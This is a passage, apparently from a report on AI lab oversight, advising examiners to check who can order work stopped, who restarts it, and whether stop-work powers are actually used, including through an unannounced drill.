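Finally, the examiner should ask for the policy on who can halt work against a manager's wishes. The examiner should also ask who last used this power and when, who restarted the work, and whether the person who stopped it still has the same job. According to CIOL, either a researcher or a monitoring system can order Control Room to stop a job. The power to restart work matters just as much, as it did when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July. If the regulator tells a company at a British nuclear site to halt a reorganisation, the company cannot decide for itself when to resume.

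If nobody has used the power to stop work for years, the work may have been safe, or staff may have been afraid to order a stop. A drill can help show which. With the chief executive's agreement, a junior engineer orders a stop on a busy afternoon, and her manager does not know it is an exercise. An examiner then checks whether the work is still stopped an hour later.
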